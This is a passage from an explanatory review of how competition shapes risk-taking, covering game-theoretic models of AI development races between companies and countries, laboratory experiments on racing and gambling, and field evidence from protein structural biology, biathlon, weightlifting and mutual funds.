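| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
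| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the whole reduction to the level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the whole reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will respond three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

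These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's 7.5 per cent is the part of this assumed speed that discounting and the hazard externality could not explain. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest fits the assumed speed, because the other two forces alone would make the companies go faster.

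Delay reduces danger in the model because each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8 per cent. If the companies learned nothing about safety while they waited, slowing down would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them. The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt. It maximises the companies' joint payoff, which excludes what customers lose by waiting for better AI. A rule that can delay the finish by at most a year lowers the risk only to 47 per cent.

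Making companies spend more on safety reduces risk much less if they keep racing. When Gan raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies move more of the remainder into capability, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

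### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The two shipyards were in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. People who want their country to race to AGI often describe its situation this way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in a country's interest, even if the country is likely to win. The table shows how they revise one country's payoffs. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

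| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They lower the payoff when both sides race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control over AI and preventive war. They also lower the payoff to a lone racer because being first may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect. A rival could steal the winning model, sabotage the project, or be close enough behind to defend itself.

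After these changes, a country neither gains nor loses by racing if its rival holds back, and it still does better to race if its rival races. A nervous government would therefore probably race. So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need to claim that a country can influence its rival. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too, while restraint, agreements and perhaps deterrence make the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does.

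If a lone racer did worse than a country in mutual restraint, the race would be a coordination game, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon becomes a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI with goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. Which game applies may thus depend on how likely one thinks disaster is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates.

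Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how quickly rivals can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is not one while the firms can see each other's progress. At low hazard both prefer to race, and at intermediate hazard they face a coordination problem. But if a firm can hide its progress for long enough, the intermediate case becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which joint restraint breaks down even though both firms prefer it.

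### Watching rivals

Armstrong's teams are safest when they know nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see each other to cooperate. The models differ because Armstrong's teams each make a single choice, so they can use information only to judge how hard they have to race. In a continuing race, a firm can also use it to reward a rival's restraint and respond to cheating. A firm that secretly goes at full speed for a time L builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

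Even in a race with a single choice, information about rivals can help safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may cut corners if they are close.

Faster information can also undermine cooperation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. If each firm trusts the other too little, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, both may stop immediately, but better monitoring can prevent this because each firm then loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

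### More competitors, or one careful one

In most of the models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's scenario the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. In the model by Han and colleagues, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe competitor, who then wins, so regulators have to do more to support safe play.

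Safety may depend on who competes with whom as well as on the number of competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks. When every competitor had the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. When a few had many rivals and most had few, unsafe play became much less common. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on its few best-connected members.

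The models disagree more sharply about what one competitor can achieve by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. Gan is less hopeful. If one of the three companies in his model cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. This lowers the risk to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one company would even make its rivals speed up.

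In Gan's model, each company chooses a single pace for the whole period, so none can promise to slow down if the others do. Such a promise supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether a careful company could change its rivals' behaviour therefore depends largely on whether they could verify its restraint and respond before the race ended.

### Sharing the findings

The most drastic remedy in these models is for every company to publish its capability discoveries immediately. Gan finds that this would slow the race to the same pace as under a common rule. No company could get ahead by working faster, because its rivals would have the results at once. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry and bring the shared danger closer, so the company would weigh all of that danger against the benefit of finishing sooner.

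Armstrong's formula suggests that sharing could have the opposite effect. If sharing made all the teams equally capable and they knew it, the lead Δ would be zero, and so would the winner's safety level. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can share what they know and still win by cutting safety at the end, whereas in Gan's model a company that hurries cannot keep any advantage from it.

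Sharing would therefore have to be complete and continue until the race ends. A company that published its findings six months late would keep a six-month head start, and one that held back its best work would again have a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model does not include, could also use the published findings.

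## Experiments with people who compete for rank

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment from 2024 and 2025 in which 338 people, recruited online, played a version of the race that Han and colleagues had simulated. Each player was paired with another at random and asked to represent a company racing a rival for technological supremacy.

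In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine rounds. Whoever has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share them. Players also earn points in each round. Two safe players get 1 point each and two unsafe players get 2 each, but if only one plays unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other 0.6.

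At the end of the race, a player who has won or tied may suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser faces no setback and keeps the payments from the rounds.

### A race of nine rounds

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same race to language models and set out the payoffs in full in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90 per cent and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe gets 9 points from the rounds and 50 from half the prize, or 59 in all.

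One unsafe round is enough to win. The player finishes half a step ahead and collects 8 points from the safe rounds, 2.4 from the unsafe one and the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. The chance of a setback is a ninth of 90 per cent, or 10 per cent, so the player earns 99.4 points on average. A player who is unsafe in every round would collect 121.6 points but has a 90 per cent chance of losing them, so the average is 12.2. The table also shows the other two caps.

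| Average points against a rival who always plays safe | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe round | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always unsafe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

A small cut in safety therefore raises a player's expected score considerably at every cap, as long as the rival doesn't respond. If both players are unsafe throughout at the 90 per cent cap, they tie and can expect only 6.8 points each. One of them would do better to lose on purpose by playing safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight. That player finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect 11.8.

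### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as an expected one. They predicted that people would play safe more often when the cap was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would be related to how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. People chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time at both caps, and their choices in the gamble did not predict who would play unsafe.

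At the 10 per cent cap, they chose it 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and its members may have differed in other ways. For example, 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the groups with the 60 and 90 per cent caps. An analysis that adjusted for nationality and for the influence of paired players on each other found no clear difference between the caps.

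The researchers found the patterns behind the paper's title by searching the data afterwards. Among people who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were about 90 per cent higher if the rival had just played unsafe. In the model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

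The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, people who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. After rounds in which a player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated difference was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these patterns as causal, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

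They also acknowledge that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Unsafe development paid more in each round even without the prize, so some people might have chosen it without a rival. The experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play the race caused.

### The same gamble without a rival

To measure the effect of competition, Embrey and colleagues gave people the same task twice and changed only how they earned money from it. They used the contest devised by Seel and Strack, in which players watch a project gain or lose value at random and decide when to stop.

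The players were 240 students at Maastricht University. Each project started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second, with a downward tendency that was weak, moderate or strong depending on the group. In the contest, the student in each pair who stopped at the higher value won €1.50. In the solo version, the final value determined the student's chance of winning the same €1.50. A value of 15 gave a 50 per cent chance, and 18 gave 60 per cent.

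In theory, students should gamble in the contest but stop immediately when they play alone. The table shows what they did in the last five rounds of each version.

| Chance of rising at each step | Did not stop at once: contest | Did not stop at once: alone | Average final value: contest | Average final value: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 96% | 95% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47% | 82% | 79% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
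| 34% | 26% | 36% | 14.7 | 14.4 |

As the theory predicted, the moderately bad gamble caused the largest losses in the contest. Students lost 14 per cent of their starting value, more than the predicted 8.6 per cent. But they lost just as much when they played alone. Without the solo rounds, the experiment would have seemed to confirm that contests make people gamble. Many students seem to have enjoyed gambling, or preferred doing something to watching a graph that no longer mattered.

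With the moderately bad gamble, students who began with the contest were 12.5 percentage points more likely to gamble in it than when they later played alone. They were also more likely to stop at once if their previous opponent had finished at the starting value. Their results showed the predicted pattern of small gains and occasional large losses in the contest, but not in the solo rounds.

With the worst gamble, competition seems to have made some students more careful. Students learned to stop sooner as they gained experience, but those who began with the contest became more willing to gamble once they were playing alone. Allowing for experience, this group was about 26 percentage points less likely to gamble in the contest than alone. Students who began with the solo rounds showed almost no such difference. Embrey and colleagues suggest that trying to win had displaced the urge to gamble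 for its own sake.

### A gamble that could not help

In Seel and Strack's contest, a gamble that loses on average can still improve a player's chance of winning. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students a gamble that could only reduce their chance of winning. In each of fifteen rounds, every student started with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of success. Whoever had the most points in the group at the end of the round won a cash prize.

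The best bet is zero, whatever the others do. In a group of four, a student who bets less than the other three wins the prize whenever all three lose their lotteries, which happens 51 per cent of the time. A student who bets more than somebody else has to win the lottery to win the prize, so wins it at most 20 per cent of the time.

| Group | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
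| Two players | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players, who learn the winner's points | 50.5 | 20% |

In the first round, only 7 per cent of the students in the last of these groups bet nothing. A successful bet paid four times the stake. When Eriksen and Kvaløy raised this to ten times for another group, the average bet hardly changed, so it seems the students had not simply mistaken points for money.

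Students who learned the winner's points bet more, even though this gave them a chance to see that cautious players often won. If all four players bet, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one wins the lottery, so the winner was often a lucky gambler. The higher the winner's points, the more the others tended to bet in the next round. Students in this group who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 points in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five. Students also learned some caution, as those who saw somebody win with exactly 100 points were more likely to bet nothing themselves.

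Eriksen and Kvaløy conclude that competition itself leads people to take excessive risks, perhaps because they follow a rule of thumb that winners must be bold. Bets were indeed higher in larger groups and when students heard about the winner. However, the experiment had no solo version, and the Maastricht students' behaviour suggests that some people would have bet anyway. The best strategy may also be easier to work out against one opponent than against three, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect the difficulty of the problem.

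### Seeing how rivals are doing

The racing shipyard had to decide how many pipe joints to inspect before moving on. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, gave 400 students at Florida State University a similar choice. For each question, students saw fifteen face-down cards, each red or green, and had to say which colour was in the majority. They had to turn over at least five cards before answering, but had only 100 turns for a block of questions. A student who turned over every card could answer seven questions, while one who turned over five per question could answer twenty. Students gained a point for each correct answer and lost a point for each wrong one.

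Everyone earned $1.50 a point in the first block. In the second, about half the students continued at that rate. The rest competed in groups of five, in which the top scorer earned $2.50 a point, the bottom scorer 50 cents and the others $1.50. Some students learned how many cards the others in their group had been turning over, how they had scored, or both. Others learned nothing about anyone else.

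Among students who knew nothing about the others, those who competed for rank answered about 1.2 fewer questions and so checked more cards. Among students who knew something, those who competed answered about one more question and so checked fewer cards. A typical student answered thirteen, so neither effect was large, and the first was only weakly significant. Averaged over all the groups, competing for rank had no reliable effect on risk.

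This resembles the result in Armstrong's model, where teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. Among students who saw only their group's scores and competed for rank, those further behind the top scorer took more risk, which fits the idea that laggards gamble. But students also took more risk the further they were ahead of the bottom scorer, which doesn't fit the idea that leaders play safe.

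Students who turned over only five cards per question had the highest expected score in this game, although the expected scores for all the strategies were close together. Those who competed still earned more for every extra point, so they were not competing on rank alone. The experiment therefore shows how competing for rank affects people's willingness to act on less evidence, but not whether it makes them take risks that lower their average result.

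A related experiment also found that the effect of competition depended on feedback. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave 280 students 100 points in each of nine rounds and let them invest any part of them in a lottery that gained 17 per cent on average. Some students kept what they earned. The others played in groups of three, and only the student with the most points at the end won a prize of 600 kroner, then worth about $108. Some students made a choice and saw the results every round, and others only every three rounds. Those who competed saw their rivals' results whenever they saw their own.

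| Average investment out of 100 | Results every round | Results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students keep their own earnings | 49 | 59 |
| Only the top student wins | 60 | 55 |

When students saw results every round, those who competed invested 11 points more than those who kept their own earnings. When results came every three rounds, those who competed invested 4 points less, although over the whole game this difference could easily be due to chance. Students who were trailing took more risk than those in the lead. Competing students invested more when results were frequent, but that difference was also modest, and Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) call it only a tendency in the published version.

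### Rank without a prize

In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested whether people respond to a ranking when no money depends on it. They gave investment decisions to 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Some participants could see their rank but earned nothing extra for a high position, while others competed for money.

The students took more risk only when they competed for money. The professionals who were performing poorly took more risk even when the ranking had no effect on their pay. Publishing a league table might therefore be enough to give an organisation a relative objective, even without a prize. The experiment can't show whether finance teaches people to care about rank or attracts people who already do.

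In an earlier portfolio experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014), students who were behind chose investments with a small chance of a large gain, and those who were ahead chose investments with a small chance of a large loss. Brookins and colleagues note that this happened whether or not the students' pay depended on rank. But Embrey and colleagues point out that taking more risk in both of these experiments also raised the average return. Someone who takes more risk to improve their rank may therefore end up with a better portfolio, while a shipyard that skips inspections seldom gets a comparable benefit.

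### Being first with the answer

In most of these experiments, people competed to finish with the most points and earned nothing for answering a question sooner than a rival. Scientists often compete to be first, because the second person to make a discovery gets much less credit. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested how competing to be first affects the amount of evidence people gather. The journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they ran the main experiment, so it would have published the results whichever way they came out.

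Students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess which of two hidden colours was more common. They could uncover one tile a second and guess whenever they liked. They earned 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one. Students without a rival had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could. The others played against the record of an earlier student who had solved the same grids, and earned nothing for any grid that the earlier student had guessed correctly in less time.

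Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles before guessing and guessed less accurately. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could have got ahead by working faster instead of gathering less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them work faster, but the result was inconclusive.

Students without a rival were also under time pressure, because they had a 20-minute limit and every second spent on one grid left less time for the next. Students with a rival had no such limit and only had to complete the same grids as the earlier student. The experiment therefore compares competing against a rival with working under a time limit, and competing made students check less. This is close to the difference between a shipyard racing a competitor and one working to a deadline. But students with a rival could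 also finish the game sooner by hurrying, which may explain part of the difference. Tiokhin and Derex also did not assign students entirely at random, because a student could compete only if there was an earlier record to compete against.

### Which experiments isolate the relative objective

Everyone in the nine-round race and *No guts, no glory* competed for rank, so these two experiments can show only how people behave once they are in a contest. The stopping game, the card game and the lottery with frequent or infrequent results isolate the effect of competing for rank, because people also did the same task without competing. The experiment with finance professionals isolates it too, and also separates rank from pay. The tile game only partly isolates it, because the time limit changes along with the objective.

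In the card game and the lottery, competing for rank raised risk-taking when people had regular news of their rivals, and otherwise seemed to lower it slightly. The finance professionals could see their position, and the students in the tile game learned at once when a rival had beaten them to an answer. These results suggest that competing for rank does not always make people reckless, and that it has most effect when they are often reminded where they stand.

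Seeing a rival's results is not enough by itself to make people take more risks. The Maastricht students saw their opponent's result after every round of the contest, and on average they gambled about as much as they did alone. They could not win by being quicker. In the tile game, where speed could decide who got the reward, competition clearly reduced checking.

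## Field data from science, sport and fund management

Scientists face much the same choice as the students in the tile game, but over months or years and with their careers at stake. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this choice among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same project. Each decides how long to work before publishing. More time improves the work, though by less and less, and whoever publishes first gets more of the credit. Neither can see the other's progress.

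A scientist without a rival keeps working until the improvement from a little more time no longer makes up for the delay. If Q is the quality of the work, Q′ the rate at which it is improving and r the discount rate, this happens when Q′/Q = r. A possible rival makes the scientist stop sooner, while the work is still improving quickly. Hill and Stein show that, when both scientists reason this way, they stop at the point where

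Q′/Q = r + gL / (Δ(2 − gL))

g is the probability that a rival has started the same project, L is the share of the winner's credit that the loser does not get, and Δ is the longest head start that either could have. If second place earned full credit, L would be zero and a scientist with a rival would work as long as one without. A funder who cared only about the knowledge, and not about who produced it, would want the same.

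A project's importance does not appear in the formula, because it raises the value of both quality and priority. It matters only because it attracts more scientists, which raises g. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

### Measuring haste in the Protein Data Bank

Most journals require biologists to deposit a protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before it is published. To solve a structure, a team usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The team can usually get a more accurate structure by spending longer on the crystal or the model.

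Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model predicts data the team set aside for testing, and how many angles in the protein's backbone are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists cannot exaggerate them.

The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure. Hill and Stein measured how long a team worked as the time between these dates, which leaves out any months spent growing the crystal. They counted a project as a race if two teams independently deposited structures of nearly identical proteins before either structure became public.

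To estimate how promising a project looked beforehand, they predicted its citations from facts scientists would already have known, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained about 18 per cent of the variation in papers' citation rankings.

Hill and Stein then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Their main sample was 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories. The promising structures were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, though only roughly one in ten of them was. Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, a drop that large would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

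Promising proteins may be harder to solve, but adjusting for size, which tends to increase difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap also can't be explained entirely by careless scientists choosing fashionable projects. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still about half a standard deviation worse. The difference in speed was smaller in this comparison and no longer statistically significant.

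A more direct test gave a weaker result. Teams that were in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein reply that recorded races are a poor measure of how much competition the scientists expected. A team may hurry because it expects a rival who never appears, or take its time because it does not know it has one.

They therefore looked for something that would make races more likely without affecting quality in any other way, and chose whether the protein was human. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Teams finished work on them about two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. But if the extra races caused the whole drop in quality, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard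 to believe. Either the recorded races greatly understate how much more competition scientists expect over human proteins, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

### Scientists with less reason to race

Better evidence comes from structural genomics groups, which were publicly funded to solve the structures of many different kinds of protein and release the results. They published papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to care about being first.

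These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, whereas other laboratories spent less time on them. Both produced unpromising structures of similar quality. Quality fell as structures became more promising, but much more steeply in the other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two declines to competition. By this measure, competition lowered the quality of promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

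They consider 0.4 a conservative estimate, because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about priority. But the comparison assumes that the difference in difficulty between promising and unpromising proteins was the same in both groups. The structural genomics groups generally worked on smaller and less studied proteins. If other laboratories took on the hardest of the promising proteins, part of the 0.4 reflects difficulty that the adjustment for size did not capture.

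The structural genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, probably in part because they seldom had a paper to write. Working faster therefore did not always reduce quality, since a laboratory in this field could save a great deal of time by cutting work that did not affect the accuracy of the structure.

### Asking scientists about a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and told others that this was unlikely. The biologists then estimated how long they would take to submit a paper and said which of six precautions they would take before submitting it, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code.

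Scientists who imagined a rival expected their work to take 11 months instead of 17, a reduction of about a third. Their score for precautions was only 3.4 per cent lower, though the scores for repeating key experiments and running additional ones were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Some of the scientists may have planned to work longer hours or put other projects aside. They may also have planned to do the same checks less thoroughly, which the questions could not detect.

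A larger survey of 8,237 researchers, which also covered fields such as ecology, optics and social psychology, had similar results. Scientists in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly every field they expected to take fewer precautions.

Because Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, neither the difficulty of the project nor the character of the scientist can explain these differences. But the scientists were describing what they would do, and may have been reluctant to admit they would skip a check. Only about one in ten of the structural biologists who received the survey completed it.

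### Doing the work again

A poor first structure can do harm in structural biology because improving it usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who spends six months on a rough structure that would have been good after a year. If another biologist then spends a year producing the good version, the two have taken eighteen months to get a result that needed twelve.

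Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the quality that Hill and Stein estimate was lost to competition. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Meanwhile, about 35 per cent of the original structures from laboratories outside structural genomics were not detailed enough to meet a proposed standard for designing drugs.

Hill and Stein counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats since the archive opened in 1971, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat. They assumed that each one cost $120,000, for a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Allowing for uncertainty in the unit cost widens the range to $1.5–8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

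These figures probably attribute too many repeats to racing, since better equipment would have led teams to solve some proteins again anyway. They also omit the benefit of having a rough structure sooner. On the other hand, they omit any drugs delayed because the first structure was not good enough.

A rough protein structure is only partly comparable to a thin safety margin. Repeating a key experiment is a full safety margin because it is unnecessary if the first result was right, whereas a less detailed structure is a worse product. The archive also publishes its quality scores, so a drug company can see how good a structure is, while a navy cannot see how many pipe joints a shipyard left uninspected. The closest similarity is that the team that hurried gets the credit while much of the burden of redoing the work falls on others, as with a hazard externality.

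### What it costs to come second

In Hill and Stein's model, a rival's effect depends on L, the credit a scientist loses by coming second. They estimated L in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), using 1,611 races from the Protein Data Bank. In these races, both teams had deposited their structures before either became public, so the loser had little opportunity to change the work after seeing the winner's.

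Losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning papers, a split of about 56 to 44, whereas in many of the models the winner takes the whole prize. Losing papers were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, though they tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected much worse. On average, they thought a losing paper would receive 59 per cent fewer citations, and they put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent. The figure in the archive was 3 per cent, or 8 per cent for projects similar to the one in the survey, although the archive would miss rivals whose work overlapped in other ways.

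The formula indicates how much such a belief could matter. Suppose that quality after m years of work is 1 − e^(−m), the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, there is an even chance of a rival, and neither scientist could have started more than a year before the other. The table shows how long a scientist would work under these illustrative assumptions.

| Loss of credit from coming second | Years of work | Quality reached, out of a maximum of 100% |
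|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.0 | 95% |
| 21%, as measured | 2.4 | 90% |
| 59%, as scientists expect | 1.7 | 82% |

In this example, exaggerated fear roughly doubles the time the scientist cuts. Publishing accurate figures on what losers receive might therefore reduce haste without changing the rewards.

However, scientists who lost a race also received about 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and those early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer. Losing papers that came out within a month of the winner received just as many citations as the winner, but those that came out about eight months later received only half as many. Scientists who fear a long delay may therefore be less mistaken than the average suggests.

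Teams that lost before they had deposited their structures took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing. They also broadened their work by including more proteins or analysing what the protein does. Once they could no longer be first, these scientists slowed down and tried to produce something more valuable. The comparison leaves out teams that gave up, so it covers only those determined enough to finish.

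Structural biologists once had an informal rule that limited racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish the structure. Growing a crystal depends heavily on luck, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one team has a crystal, a second adds little except pressure to hurry. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer proteins remained unsolved. More recently, some journals have promised to treat narrowly scooped papers the same as those published first, which reduces the advantage of being first.

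### Skiers and weightlifters

Measurements from sport are more precise, because athletes compete under the same rules and everyone can see who is ahead. In biathlon, competitors ski several laps, stopping between them to shoot at five targets, with a penalty for each miss. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but makes it more difficult to hold the rifle steady.

Gürtler and colleagues used professional biathlon races to test their model, in which contestants make more mistakes when they hurry. On the last stretch before the final round of shooting, athletes skied faster when more competitors were close to them and when the gaps to the next skiers ahead and behind were smaller. Those who skied faster also missed more shots on average.

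This supports the idea that competition reduces care most when rivals are close together. The result held after Gürtler and colleagues controlled for the athletes' positions and their surveyed attitudes to risk. But athletes who ski in a group can shelter one another from the wind, so some of the extra speed may not reflect a decision to take more risk.

Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can measure the risk lifters choose separately from how well they perform. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. In an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, they found that risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then declined towards the bottom of the ranking. Lifters also tended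 to underperform when they were near the top, so a failed lift does not always mean the lifter chose too heavy a weight.

The pattern fits the model by Gürtler and colleagues better than the Seel and Strack contest, in which players who start further behind gamble more. Rewards in elite weightlifting depend on relative performance and are concentrated at the top (Cambridge Judge Business School, *The ‘choke factor’*, 2017). A lifter in tenth place may gain little from moving up to eighth.

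A competitor's rank is partly a result of earlier choices. A weightlifter who opens with an easy weight will rank low after that lift and have more room for a large increase. Studies of risk and rank have to separate such planned increases from those made in response to being behind.

Trailing competitors do not always take more risk either. In *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (2017), Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach studied professional teams in two-stage contests. Their data did not support the theoretical prediction that teams behind after the first stage would take more risk in the second because they had nothing to lose.

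Averaged over many attempts, missed shots and failed lifts are a fair measure of how much risk athletes accepted. They are less informative about safety, because athletes bear nearly all the consequences of their mistakes and learn of them at once. Sport therefore cannot show how competitors behave when a rare disaster would harm someone else.

### Mutual funds at mid-year

Investors put large sums into the funds with the best returns, but they do not withdraw money from the worst funds to the same extent. As Gürtler and colleagues explain, this gives a fund manager who is behind a reason to buy riskier assets. The fund may attract many new investors if the gamble succeeds, and may lose few more than it would have lost anyway if it fails.

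In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks used monthly returns and found that funds that were behind in the middle of the year increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were ahead. But when Busse repeated the test with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

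Chance can also create a false pattern. Suppose that in a rising market some funds happen to have unusually low volatility and low returns in the first half of the year. They will be behind at mid-year, and their volatility will probably return to normal afterwards, which will make it look as if their managers increased risk to catch up.

The conflicting results may also reflect real differences between years. In *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that trailing managers increased risk relative to leaders when their jobs were fairly safe, but reduced it when they were more likely to be dismissed for poor results. The models predict that a penalty beyond losing the contest, such as dismissal, can discourage gambling.

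## High-frequency trading and the cost of checking an order

While fund managers compete over a year's returns, high-frequency traders compete in races that can last a few millionths of a second. Their computers send and cancel orders without waiting for a person to approve them, and even an automatic check for errors can make an order arrive too late.

### Why only the first order pays

Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell shares in London for £10.00 each when a jump in prices in Chicago makes them worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer, and other firms try to buy before it can. The exchange handles one message at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives first, that buyer makes a penny a share. Orders that arrive later earn nothing, however small the delay.

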